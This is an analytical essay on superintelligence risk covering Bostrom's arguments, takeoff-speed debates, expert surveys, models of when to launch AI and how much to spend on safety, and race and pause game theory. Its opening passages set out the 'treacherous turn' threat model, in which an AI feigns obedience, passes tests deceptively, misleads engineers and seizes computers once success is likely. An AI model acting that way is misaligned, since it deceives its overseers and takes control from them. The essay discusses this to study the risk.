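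Suppose the chess robot expects to win a million games if it obeys its owners, a billion if it seizes enough of the world's computers, and none if it tries to seize them and fails. Since a billion is a thousand times a million, obeying wins more games on average as long as the robot's chance of success is below one in a thousand. Below that threshold, more intelligence only makes it better at behaving as its owners wish. But if they improve it until its chance rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, its best strategy becomes trying to seize the computers, even though its goal has not changed.

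A robot that really cared about its owners would also pass the test. If both kinds of robot would pass every time, the owners cannot tell from a pass which kind they have. They would learn something only if the deceptive robot sometimes made mistakes, or if they could examine their robot's reasoning.

The turn can also happen without initial deceit. In Bostrom's other example, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. It first does this by giving helpful answers and making money, but later works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. An AI that did not mind being shut down might also malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers would learn the wrong lesson and trust its successor too much.

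Good and bad behaviour both count as signs of danger in this argument, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of it. But it does lead to a testable prediction that systems not yet very good at deception will sometimes be caught. Some models of 2025 and 2026 have acted against their instructions. That falls far short of hiding a plan until it can succeed, but it does show that training does not guarantee obedience.

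Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs what Bostrom concluded from all this. People can try to control a machine by limiting what it can do or by choosing its goals. Limits are unreliable against a superintelligence because it is likely to find ways around them that people have missed, so only the choice of goals is left. By 2014, Good's proviso that the machine be kept under control had become mainly a demand for alignment.

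### How much time would people have?

Bostrom's scenario is most dangerous if the machine improves too quickly for people or rival machines to respond. He expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take anywhere from minutes to years, and thought a period of decades unlikely. His model is simple:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty.

Once the machine does most of its own design work, effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. If the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, like compound interest. Bostrom also considers a case in which improvement gets easier as the machine gets better, so that difficulty is 1/I. The rate of improvement, which is effort divided by difficulty, is then I², and each doubling takes less time than the last. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in this case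 doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad finds almost no support for the assumption that improvement gets easier. By 2014, each doubling of computing capacity took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971, whereas Bostrom had appealed to the steady doubling on the supposition that it took roughly constant effort. Chess programs, Go programs and weather forecasts have improved only linearly while their computing power grew exponentially. Thorstad also recalls a well-known 1960 projection that extended world population growth along a similar curve and arrived at an infinite population by 2026.

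These are good reasons to reject the 18-month calculation, but weaker reasons to reject an explosion of some kind. While the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, computing capacity doubled about twenty times, a millionfold increase. If machines did the research, and the amount they could do rose even a small fraction as fast as that, it could grow faster than the amount needed. The straight line in chess also depends partly on the units. On the rating scale that players use, every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad could correctly reply that nobody knows which unit measures the ability to design AI, but that is a problem for both sides.

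Thorstad thinks slower growth would leave people who argue that AI is dangerous with more to prove, though it would not refute all their arguments. They would have to show how one machine could dominate its rivals, how it could destroy or permanently disempower humanity without extraordinary powers, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to better-informed successors. The last is the easiest to show for anyone who expects AGI within a few years.

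### What experts believed in 2012 and 2013

Few AI experts expected the change to happen in months. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

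Respondents then assumed that such a machine existed and estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years. Finally, they divided 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (median year) | Superintelligence within 2 years of it (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Extremely bad outcome (mean) |
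|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

Respondents gave another 13%, on average, to outcomes that were bad on balance, which brings the total to the 31% often quoted from this survey. They gave 52% to good or extremely good outcomes.

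The overall figures lean towards the people at the AGI conferences, who were committed to building general AI. They supplied 42% of the replies and gave the highest chance of catastrophe. The most-cited authors gave a third of that, though fewer than a third of them answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who did not reply thought differently.

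The survey is better evidence of what people believed than of what would happen. Asked which approaches might contribute most, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and only 40% chose artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading models. The worry was not new, either. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973. Of those who answered a question about an eventual takeover by machines, about half thought the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

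### Choosing the order

Bostrom doubted that people could keep refusing to build the machine, even if they thought it might be dangerous. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines his conjecture of that name as the claim that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow if scientific and technological efforts do not cease. The conjecture is more cautious than Vinge's claim that a ban would hand the machine to someone else, because it sets no date and allows that efforts might stop. It is also very hard to refute, because someone can always say that a missing technology will come later.

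Even if every technology arrives in the end, people may be able to influence which arrives first. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. A town getting both a chemical plant and a fire brigade should want the fire brigade first. For superintelligence, the principle means learning how to give a machine the right goals before learning how to make it superintelligent.

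The principle is harder to apply when the same work has both effects. Making people more intelligent, for example, might help them solve the control problem, but might also help them build the machine sooner. In Betz's reconstruction, Bostrom also considers an argument against slowing down at all. The premise is that society will prepare seriously only when a large effort to build superintelligence is under way. An effort that starts earlier starts from more primitive technology and takes longer to succeed, which gives people more time to prepare. This supports beginning early but not going quickly afterwards, so it no longer counts against slowing down now that a large effort is well under way.

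## 2003 to 2025: the first calculations of when to build and what to spend on safety

### What a delay costs

How far people should slow down depends partly on what would be lost through delay. On the impersonal view the loss looks enormous, because the people who could live in other star systems will not exist until somebody settles there. Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion possible lives would be lost for every second of delay. If people could live as simulations on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ possible lives per second.

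Bostrom concluded that this argument favors safety over haste, because a delay loses a few years of that future and extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasted just one billion, an extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose as much of it, on average, as a delay of ten million years, which is roughly the figure Bostrom gives. He advised utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, to follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", meaning the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

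The exchange rate assumes that a good life in a million years counts as much as one today. If people discounted the future by even 1% a year, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify only about one year's delay. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting, since it makes a person's suffering matter less merely because they live later.

The argument also depends on humanity having a long future to lose. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that pessimism about the risks tends to weaken the case for reducing them. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century forever, people who survived this century could expect only about four more. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk would then add about five years to the expected future, instead of ten million. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if the danger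 is temporary. A superintelligence might make it temporary by protecting people from all other dangers, but that is a further claim about what it could do.

Bostrom found no such simple rule on the person-affecting view. Extinction would have cost the six billion people then alive about 40 years each, a loss he put in the same range as the losses from poverty, hunger and disease. But some of them might live long enough to benefit from radical life extension, and he thought it unwise to put that chance below 1%. They could miss it by dying of old age or in a catastrophe, so they have a reason to want both speed and safety.

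### The best year to launch

In the 2003 calculation, waiting means lost time but isn't dangerous in itself. Good had thought it was dangerous, and a model has to include both the danger of waiting and the danger of building AI before anyone can use it to calculate when to build. In a later survey of this work, Bostrom credits the simplest such model to Binder (2021).

Let h be the background hazard and p(t) the launch risk in year t. Suppose that h is constant, that a successful launch removes it, and that the future is equally good whenever it begins. Humanity then has to survive until year t and get through the launch, so

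chance of success = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor and raises the second. The derivative is e^(−ht) × [−p′(t) − h(1 − p(t))], where −p′(t) is the speed at which launch risk is falling. Setting it to zero gives the rule for the best date:

−p′(t) ÷ (1 − p(t)) = h.

People should keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance that the launch goes well by a larger proportion than the year's other dangers lower the chance of reaching it.

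Suppose launch risk is 20% now and shrinks by about a tenth each year, so that p(t) = 0.2 × e^(−0.1t), and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Then −p′(t) is 0.1 × p(t), and the rule becomes p ÷ (1 − p) = 0.01. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to just under 1%, which takes about 30 years.

| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Launch risk | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
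| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 7.4% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 2.7% | 95.4% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 0.4% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 90.5% | under 0.001% | 90.5% |

The exact launch year hardly matters, since launching ten years too early or too late loses less than one percentage point. Launching immediately loses sixteen points and waiting a century loses nearly six, so on these numbers great haste is a worse mistake than great caution.

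The best wait changes greatly with how fast launch risk shrinks. If it shrank by only 2% a year, the best wait would be about 72 years. If it shrank by 0.4% a year or less, people should launch immediately, because waiting would hardly make the machine safer and the other dangers would keep accumulating. Surprisingly, a permanent risk would shorten the best wait slightly. If research could never bring launch risk below 5%, the best wait would be about 28 years, and people would then accept a launch risk of 6%. The rule depends mainly on how fast the risk is falling, and very little on how high it is.

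The model's results therefore depend on the speed of safety progress, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that this progress comes with time, although people could wait 30 years and learn nothing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026), a model of pacing, treats the productivity of safety work as uncertain.

Even people who agreed about p(t) might choose different dates, because they face different hazards. A government that saw a 0.4% chance each year of its own destruction would want to launch after about 16 years, at a risk of nearly 4%. That is too soon for humanity if most wars that destroy a government leave other people alive. Someone who takes the person-affecting view would count ordinary deaths in the hazard, and so would launch even sooner.

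### Growing out of danger

Binder's rule takes the background hazard as given. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) argues that people can lower it by growing richer. As people get richer, each extra dollar adds less to their well-being, while staying alive becomes worth more to them because their lives are more comfortable. An increasingly wealthy society will therefore give up some growth for a better chance of survival. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this change a "pivot to safety".

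A society may learn to build dangerous things before it is rich enough to spend much on guarding against them. Aschenbrenner called this stage the "time of perils". He argued that faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, and that even a short stagnation could do great harm. But he allowed that people may be unable to avert a catastrophe, whatever they do, if a larger economy is much more dangerous and the returns to research diminish quickly.

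Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that part of the argument holds even if people don't behave differently as they get richer. They use the term "state risk" for a hazard that depends only on which technologies exist in a given year, as it might with stockpiles of nuclear weapons. If humanity spends 40 years at a stage with a state risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is 18%. Getting through that stage in 20 years reduces the chance to 9.5%. If humanity stayed there forever, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

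The effect is stronger because people will spend more on safety as they get richer, and growth makes that happen sooner. In one simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 more years, and then falls as society spends more on safety. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself in this simulation, and if all technology suddenly advanced by ten years, that chance would rise by 0.7 percentage points.

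That result depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has an upper limit. The simulation sets γ at 1.5. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe eventually happens even if society makes the best choices by its own standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence from economics for values above 1.

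This is not an argument for building superintelligence faster, because the danger of a launch comes mainly from making the change, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this "transition risk" separately. If every new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, developing it sooner leaves the total risk the same. If running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, speed adds to the risk.

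The argument about state risk also requires everything to speed up together, including the means of protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't, with a yearly hazard of

(1 + t)^k ÷ (1 + t)².

The numerator grows with dangerous technology, and the denominator grows with safety measures, whose schedule is independent of that technology. The total hazard over all future years is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1. Speeding up only the dangerous technology can therefore take humanity from a fair chance of survival to none. AI resembles this case if safety research needs time that faster AI development does not provide. The same problem appears in Binder's example, where launching ten years earlier means ten fewer years of safety work. The growth models seem to support growth in general much better than they support rushing AI development.

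In a 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), took this to mean that people should move quickly to get past risk instead of waiting for it to pass. But 2PM also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. In that case, the safest growth rate may have an upper limit.

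Critics have also doubted that rich societies would spend on safety. In a 2019 online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that fear of conquest can drive a country to spend on dangerous technology however much its people consume. This objection is serious for AI, because a government that fears a rival's AI may grow more anxious to build its own as it becomes richer and has more to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slower growth could be safer if policy is bad enough for long enough.

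Another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, includes the objection that speed stops being safer if the coming peak of risk is high enough, as it might be with AGI. That doesn't follow from a high peak alone, because passing it quickly would still be better than passing it slowly. But a high peak could be a reason to stop before reaching it. People who stopped at a hazard of 0.01% a year would have a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years, though almost no chance of lasting a hundred thousand. If the coming peak carried a 50% risk, someone who cared mostly about the next thousand years would stop, while someone who cared about the next million would go on.

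### How long to run a risky AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, weighs the gains from AI against the risk of extinction. In its first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year it runs, it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. People have to decide when to switch it off.

Running the AI for one more year brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything. It is worth doing as long as

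value of a year of life < growth rate ÷ yearly risk,

with the value of a year of life expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left-hand side is about 6 and people should start the AI. As they get richer, their lives become more valuable, and they should stop when the figure reaches 10.

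How soon that happens depends again on γ. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, by which time they will be 55 times richer and will have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, and they should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sharply the answer can change within the range people find plausible. The "years" measure how intensively people use the AI rather than calendar time, since in this model all the growth and danger arrive at once.

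Jones's second model adds longer lives. With γ at 2, people should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9% for an AI that only raises growth to 10%. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling. But if the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit would rise to 29%. People who already have plenty of money gain much more from another century of life than from more money.

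In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk only if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, giving the future nearly full weight pushes the acceptable risk above 90%, because all the later generations live longer too. Jones and *Astronomical Waste* seem to disagree because they consider different choices. Jones compares running the AI now with never having it, so refusing means that people go on dying at the old rate forever. Bostrom asked how much delay people should accept for a better chance of reaching the same future.

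Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk is as low as it can get. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in an extension also titled *The AI Dilemma*. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version from August 2025, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

The model also rests on a moral assumption that not everyone will accept. The planner treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different. Humanity could recover from losing 10% of its population, and for anyone who takes the impersonal view, this matters more than anything else in the calculation.

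### Which work should come first

Waiting helps only if people use the time well, and the same work can be worth much more in one decade than in another. Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argued that the main reason to leave work until later is "nearsightedness". People can't see distant dangers clearly, so someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may discover that it was the wrong kind, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord therefore thought that specific research done in 2014 might well be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

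Other work benefits from an early start. A movement is easier to steer before it has trained hundreds of specialists for the wrong task. Skills and well-run organisations stay useful for years. Ord thought that an hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to begin early because each stage depends on the one before. Ord was least sure about this reason, since he didn't know how many years such research would need.

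Later events support part of Ord's argument, because researchers who expected programmers to write down a machine's goal were at least partly working on the wrong kind of machine. But one commenter replied to Ord that concrete research attracts people who want to do research, and that they learn things from it that they would never learn from planning. Ord had partly granted this, since early research can show whether a danger is real and make the subject respectable.

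His advice depended on his view that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, which he based on the survey by Müller and Bostrom. By the same reasoning, anyone who now expects AGI within a few years should reverse his order and put direct research ahead of recruitment. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their work as a portfolio. If the field may have three years or twenty, some of its members should work on today's models while others train people who will be useful only if AI takes longer to arrive.

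### What safety is worth

In his 2025 paper on spending, Jones starts from the value of around $10 million that US government agencies place on a life when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 1% of that, or $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger would arrive within twenty years, people could spread the payment over that time, at around 5% of GDP a year.

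Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it infected. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by staying at home and doing less business. He claims only that people have made sacrifices of this size for risks of this size, not that the amount was right.

The $100,000 would be a fair price for removing the whole risk, but real spending removes only some of it. Jones's formula for the best share of GDP, s, allows for this:

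s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the extinction risk, and V, about 180, is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1% and a cautious 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

In the main case of Jones's full model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This case assumes that the risk arrives after ten years, that spending can eliminate at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The figure is much higher than 1.8% mainly because spending is more effective in this case, with η working out at about 0.275 instead of 0.01. The table shows how the result changes when Jones varies only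 this assumption.

| Share of the avoidable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | Best spending per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP | 0.93% |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP | 0.57% |

Spending on safety should be highest when it works moderately well. If it works badly, people get little for their money, and if it works very well, they can remove most of the risk cheaply.

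If it works badly enough, they should spend nothing. In Jones's model this happens when

(years available) × (share of the avoidable risk that one year's GDP eliminates) × (value of the avoidable risk, in years of GDP)

comes to less than 1. In the main case it is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, it would be 0.6, and even the first dollar would be wasted.

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in almost all the others. The average is therefore a poor guide to any single case, and mostly reflects how likely Jones made it that spending would be useless. He let the risk vary only up to 2%, although he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate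 was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When he let it vary up to 10%, the average share rose to 20.7%. In his main case, also counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

### What people actually spend

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts one per cent of US GDP at about $290 billion a year (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten). Private investors in the United States put about the same amount, $285.9 billion, into AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

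Charitable funders spend far less on making AI safe. The best recent figures are in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which collects estimates for 2026. The total on the website of Longview, which directs donors' money, rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year, which suggests about $350 million for the full year. Macroscopic plans to give $100 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give between $20 million and $40 million. Together these come to nearly half a billion dollars, about one six-hundredth of Jones's 1%.

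This leaves out several other funders and everything that governments and AI companies spend. Any total also depends on what counts as safety spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 on reducing existential risks of all kinds. They think it is probably far too low, because it excludes the cost of regulation and spending that reduces the risk but is done for other reasons. But counting the omitted spending would not easily close the gap. If companies and governments spent twenty times as much as these three funders, the total would still be only about $10 billion.

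One objection is that money can't buy safety if nobody knows what to fund. If a few thousand people work on the problem, $290 billion would come to roughly $100 million a year for each of them. They couldn't spend it well, and new researchers take years to train. Jones's model allows for this, and ineffective spending is one reason the best amount can be zero. The objection seems to succeed against spending several per cent of GDP next year, because nobody has evidence that spending on that scale would be nearly as effective as he assumes.

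This objection does much less to weaken the case for a smaller increase. Doubling the half-billion dollars spent each year would cost about $5 billion more over ten years. By Jones's reasoning, removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $34 trillion in all. The extra money would therefore pay for itself if it removed one part in 7,000 of the risk, taking it from 1% to 0.99986%. An objector would have to believe that another $5 billion could not reduce the risk by that much.

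*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a model in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can either raise or lower the risk. Giving developers money without conditions might therefore not improve safety. Jones suggests looking at a tax on the chips that AI runs on, with the revenue going to safety research. Such a tax would also make speed more expensive and charge the companies for a risk that falls mostly on other people.

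People can also become safer by giving up economic activity, which doesn't require a list of projects to fund. Americans got most of their protection against Covid-19 this way, and they could protect themselves against AI by using it less or launching it later. This avoids the shortage of researchers, but it works only if the delay makes the machine safer, which depends on the speed of safety progress in Binder's rule.

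Research funding could increase that speed. If it doubled the rate at which launch risk shrinks in the 30-year example, from 10% a year to 20%, the best wait would fall to about 18 years, and the chance of success would rise from 96.1% to 97.7%. This gives people who are impatient for superintelligence a reason to fund safety research.

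## 2013 to mid-2026: whether rivals could agree not to build it

Binder's rule gives the best launch date for a developer who can choose when superintelligence is launched. If several companies or countries are trying to build it, none of them can make that choice alone, because a rival may launch a more dangerous design while they wait for a safer one. In 1993 Vinge thought this made bans pointless. Whether he was right depends largely on how bad the rivals think losing the race would be compared with a disaster, and on whether they can verify what the others are doing.

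### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

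Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on its enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled it is, or how skilled the others are. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth about AI research, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.) A team that gives up a little safety becomes slightly more likely to win, and slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Teams keep cutting until the two effects balance, at

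safety level = range of skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or at 1 if this comes to more than 1. The range of skill matters because when teams differ widely, the most skilled one usually wins anyway, and cutting corners gains little.

If the range is 1, two bitter rivals each settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Each of the five has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so its precautions will probably make no difference, but it gains as much by going a little faster as it would with two teams. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the chance of disaster in other cases.

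| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every comparison in the table, friendlier teams are safer, and so are ignorant ones. Information is dangerous because the runner-up can use it to work out exactly how much safety it must give up to overtake. A bitter runner-up thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it will make that trade as long as it has any safety left to give up. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. A leader that is 0.1 ahead must cut its safety level to 0.1 and accept a 90% chance of disaster.

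This seems to favour secrecy, but later work suggests the opposite. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that share the danger and choose how fast to advance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their results as showing that the firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot make a deal. Firms that can see each other's progress can slow down together, and speed up again if one of them stops cooperating. Openness is probably more useful than secrecy to anyone who wants an agreement.

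There is some evidence that people behave like the runner-up in the model. In an experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They tended to respond to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though no participant's life was at risk.

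The worst figures in the table come from teams that think losing is as bad as a disaster. Suppose two rivals instead thought the gap between losing and a disaster was as large as the gap between winning and losing. Their enmity would be 0.5, and they would choose full safety if they didn't know any team's skill, including their own. Five teams would do the same only if they thought the first gap was four times the second.

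### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models whether a country might want a moratorium, or agreed pause, for purely selfish reasons. Each of two countries either races or pauses. If one wins safely, it gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner's machine escapes control, both get −C, which can be far worse than losing. The chance of this catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

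If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1.

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain the result of the race is. If the rivals are equal (q = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is fairly low (σ = 0.1), a country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The payoffs are as follows.

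| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123C |
| **Race** | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.425 − 0.150C |

If C is below about 1.6, each country does best to race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does best to copy the other, so a pause will last if they trust each other. If C is above about 8.9, each does best to pause even if the other races.

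Losing counts as zero, so a C of 1.6 means catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below losing as winning is above it. A government that thought catastrophe meant the death of its whole population would surely set C higher. A mutual pause is therefore in the interest of any government that believes these numbers.

Governments may not believe them. If a country's leaders agree about how much speed they would gain by racing but think the risk is 1% instead of 15%, C has to exceed about 38 before they would join even a rival who had already paused. Roussel and colleagues concentrate on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be, but how likely leaders think it is matters just as much, and people disagree far more about the likelihood.

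A pause is also harder to keep when one country is behind. If the leader would win 88% of races in which both countries made the same choice, the leader should pause and the laggard should race when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The laggard should race because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Sharing the benefits would help. Between equal rivals, giving the loser 30% of the value of winning would lower the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9.

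The model's largest weakness is how it defines a pause. When both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. Neither loses anything by waiting or has to work out how to make the machine safe. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits and might end with the safety problem unsolved. The result is therefore better evidence about whether rivals would take precautions than about whether they would stop.

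Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite the November 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. But a government can found an institute to test AI models while still trying to build the best ones. They also cite President Biden's October 2023 order that developers share safety test results, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

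### Technologies people have held back

If Vinge was right, such calculations would not matter, because somebody would always build a sufficiently valuable machine. Grace (2022) examined this belief in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, at a time when many people who feared AI had hardly considered trying to slow it down. Grace thought they were applying a double standard, since they were willing to attempt the enormously difficult task of making a superintelligence safe.

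Grace listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear power, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Some technologies go undeveloped for years even though nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

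Grace also denied that coordination requires something like a world government. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because almost nobody wants to. If people became convinced that a superintelligence would kill whoever built it, they would need no treaty to leave it alone. That is true, but people are not convinced, and a developer who thinks the risk is 5% may still want to take it. The examples are also mostly of delay rather than permanent restraint, but many people who want to stop AI want to stop it only until it is safe.

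Four cases are especially useful for judging whether people could hold back AI, because in each one scientists or governments tried to stop something.

In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they weren't sure they could contain the results. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with guidelines that still ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept limits voluntarily when they face a new danger. The halt held at least partly because the researchers were few, worked mostly in universities, and had to wait only months. AI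 researchers resemble them mainly in being unsure whether they can contain what they make, but the leading ones work for companies that have invested enormous sums and would lose customers by waiting.

Human germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit, is a better match for AI in one respect, because countries might expect it to give them an advantage over their rivals. Yet hardly anyone does it, and Grace points out that countries got there without explicitly coordinating. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, China imprisoned him. Most people find the practice repugnant, and any advantage to a country would take decades to appear. Neither barrier applies to AI, which people use every day and which makes money immediately.

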